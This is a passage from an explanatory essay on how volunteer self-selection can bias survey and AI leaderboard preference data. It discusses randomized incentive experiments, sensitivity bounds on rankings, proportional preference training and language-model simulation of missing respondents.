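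In *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, Bailey (2025) used a deterrent instead of a reward. In March 2019, 3,573 members of an Ipsos panel received either an ordinary political survey or a choice of surveys on politics, sports, movies or health. In the group given a choice, only those who chose politics counted as respondents. The response rate was 61 percent for the ordinary survey and 22 percent for the group given a choice. Bailey then combined a weighting model and a prediction model in a doubly robust estimate that allows the decision to respond to depend on a person's answers.

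| | Ordinary weights | Bailey's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Absolutely certain" to vote | 75% | about 57% |
| White Midwesterners who approved of Trump | 43% | 58% |
| Republicans who supported the 2017 tax cuts | 64% | 48% |
| Democrats who opposed athletes kneeling during the anthem | 20% | 36% |

Trump's approval rating in the whole sample showed no sign of this kind of selection, so an overall figure can look accurate even when the figures for some groups are far off. The last two rows suggest that people eager to discuss politics hold stronger partisan views than others in their party. People eager to rate chatbots might likewise have stronger tastes than other users, though nobody seems to have tested this.

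Bailey had no true answers to check these opinions against. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, offer better evidence because they could check their results against administrative records. They assigned payments at random in a survey about work during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the records showed large differences between people who took part and people who didn't. The model Dutz and colleagues built from the random payments gave narrower ranges than other methods and results closer to the truth.

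The incentive must appeal equally to both sides. A free chatbot subscription would mostly attract people who like AI, so cash is safer. Bailey warns that an incentive that draws in mainly one side can make the corrected estimate worse than one from ordinary weighting.

Randomly varying how people are recruited helps only if it affects who responds. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) describes a survey that randomly varied an advance postcard, the study's title, the order of the questions and whether a prepaid reward was visible. Together these changes had no clear effect on who responded (p = 0.418), so the researchers used records of repeated contact attempts instead. Incentives and reminders had more effect in an email survey of professors. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) reports a response rate of 1.9 percent with neither,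 and about 4.5 percent with two reminders and both a gift card lottery and a charity donation. Even then, more than 95 percent of the professors did not respond, so their answers would have to be inferred with a model.

Bailey's 2024 book, *Polling at a Crossroads*, recommends keeping conventional weights if such an experiment shows no sign of selection on the answer, and using a model of selection if it does. An experiment with a weak incentive may miss this selection because it brings in too few reluctant people. Arena could run a cheap version by reminding a random half of its visitors to vote after they have read both responses. That would test only the last stage of selection, because people who never visit the site would not see the reminder.

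### How much selection would change the ranking?

An analyst with no random sample and no experiment can still report how strong the selection would have to be to overturn a result. Meng's identity gives the error for any assumed value of ρ. Suppose one million of a billion AI users each compare model A with three rivals. The table gives A's share of the votes and the range of possible true shares if |ρ| is no greater than a given limit.

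| A against | Share of votes | ρ between −0.002 and 0.002 | ρ between −0.005 and 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 53% | 49.8% to 56.1% | 45.1% to 60.7% |
| C | 58% | 54.9% to 61.1% | 50.1% to 65.5% |
| D | 70% | 67.0% to 72.8% | 62.3% to 76.7% |

The usual confidence interval for each share is only about ±0.1 points, but A's lead over B does not hold across even the narrower range of ρ. Its lead over C barely holds across the wider range, and its lead over D holds comfortably across both. A leaderboard could reasonably list A and B as tied.

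Most people find a correlation of 0.002 hard to interpret. Near an even split, it means that A's supporters were about 13 percent more likely to vote than B's, while a correlation of 0.005 means they were about 38 percent more likely. Someone who knows where the site found its users can at least argue about whether a 13 percent gap is realistic.

The calculation is easy, but the result depends entirely on the chosen limits. In this example, hidden enthusiasm would exceed both limits, because an estimate of 50 percent when the truth is 38 implies a ρ of about 0.008. One way to choose a limit is to measure how far weighting on age or AI use moves the result, then suppose that an unrecorded trait matters twice as much. Votes from a random sample of people on even a few of the same pairs give a better guide. If the volunteers' votes on those pairs are off by 8 points, an analyst has little reason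 to assume an error of only 3 points on the rest.

### Groups that nobody recorded

Kim and colleagues address a different problem, in which the raters fall into groups but nobody knows who belongs to which group. They define each group by its favorite response and try to make the model write each response with a frequency that is about equal to the share of people who favor it.

Everyone whose favorite is response A will choose it over any other response, so the share of people who favor A can't be larger than the smallest share who choose it in any comparison. Kim and colleagues calculate this upper limit for each response and make the model produce responses with frequencies proportional to these limits.

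The table applies their formula to the 23 voters from the earlier example, where the Bradley–Terry model would rank C first.

| Response | Worst result | People whose favorite it is | Chance that the model writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35%, against C | 35% | 28% |
| B | 48%, against A | 39% | 38% |
| C | 43%, against B | 26% | 34% |

A model trained only to maximize its Bradley–Terry score would always write C, the favorite of about a quarter of the voters. The new method gives all three groups a reasonable share without using anyone's full ranking.

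The limits don't determine the exact shares. If half the raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pairwise comparison is a tie and B is nobody's favorite. If half instead rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every comparison is still a tie, but B is the favorite of half the raters. Votes on pairs can't distinguish these populations, however many are collected, unless the data also show which votes came from the same person.

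Proportional answers also win fewer comparisons. Kim and colleagues tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. For each movie, they divided how often a system recommends it by the share of people who favor it, and used the lowest ratio as the proportionality score. Their method scored 0.49, where 1 would be perfect, and its recommendations won 60 percent of comparisons against a randomly chosen movie. Standard preference training won 78 percent but scored zero on proportionality. Developers can adjust a setting in the method to get results between these two. In a test with a language model and simulated people who had favorite colors, the method scored only 0.09 on proportionality, compared with zero for DPO.

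This method cannot account for people who did not volunteer, because its "population" consists of the raters in the dataset. If 40 percent of the public favors B but B wins only 10 percent of the volunteers' votes against A, the method puts B's support at no more than 10 percent. It protects a minority that votes, and developers could weight the votes to make that minority's share more accurate. To set the weights, they would still need demographics or other information about the people who did not volunteer.

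### Simulated people

A language model can also predict how people missing from the dataset would have voted. This costs little, but it relies on the model having learned the preferences of people who may be poorly represented in its training data.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports an experiment, first published in 2024, in which 267 volunteers in Brazil made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programs in the 2022 presidential election. The researchers trained language models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 on some volunteers' choices, age, education, politics and other characteristics, then used the models to predict other volunteers' choices. The best model was right 77 percent of the time.

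The researchers also tested whether predicted choices could replace those of missing people. The proposals' win rates among a random 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained about 30 percent of the variation in the whole group's win rates. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75 percent. When the sample was a random quarter of the volunteers, the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points.

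This large improvement has little to do with self-selection, because the 13 people were a random sample of the group they had to represent. The predictions reduced chance error, but there was no selection bias to remove. The study does not try to estimate what Brazilians in general think. Its models were also less accurate for conservatives and for people without a college education, who are scarce on sites where most volunteers are highly educated.

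In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) have a language model play many characters with different values and dispositions, without trying to match the public's demographics. They then weight the characters so that their combined answers to some survey questions match the public's known answers, and test the weighted group on other questions from the same survey. This is much like weighting volunteers, except that the people are simulated.

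Across 14 surveys from Pew's American Trends Panel, the method's average squared error was 0.014, at a cost of about 80 cents per survey. It did 41 percent better than simply prompting a model to answer. If the average is over answer options, an error of 0.014 means the estimated share for an option was typically off by about 12 percentage points, which is as large as the error that weighting by age left in the enthusiasm example. The method also needs real answers from the target population to set its weights, so a leaderboard would have to survey the public about some responses first.

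Other experiments also found that simulated answers need to be corrected with real ones. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) found that telling a model which demographic group to imitate did not reliably help. Adjusting its answers to match real survey results improved them by 16.3 percent on average, sometimes with only one to ten examples, but made them worse for some groups. In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2025), an untrained Qwen3-4B model was about six times as far from the true distribution as a small random sample of real answers. After training on that sample, the model was closer than the sample itself, and the method reduced the amount of real data needed by 53 to 69 percent. Here too the real data were a random sample, so the reduction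 may not carry over to volunteers.

A simulation can also match the public's answers to each survey question but combine them wrongly within individuals. Suppose half of the public likes short responses and half likes cautious ones. If these are the same people, half the public wants a response that is both short and cautious, but if they are different people, nobody does. A simulation that gets both proportions right but the overlap wrong could choose the wrong response.

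Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested for this problem using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They checked whether the models' answers reproduced the real correlations between questions, such as when groups that score high on one question also score high on another. A model trained on each group's online posts came closer to the real answer shares than one that was only instructed to imitate the group. However, the instructed model was marginally better at reproducing the correlations, and neither matched them well.

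These results come from phi-3 (a small model from 2024) and a model trained on Reddit posts, so today's best models may do better. Before using one to fill gaps in preference data, a developer should have it predict the choices of real people from the missing groups and compare the correlations as well as the win rates.
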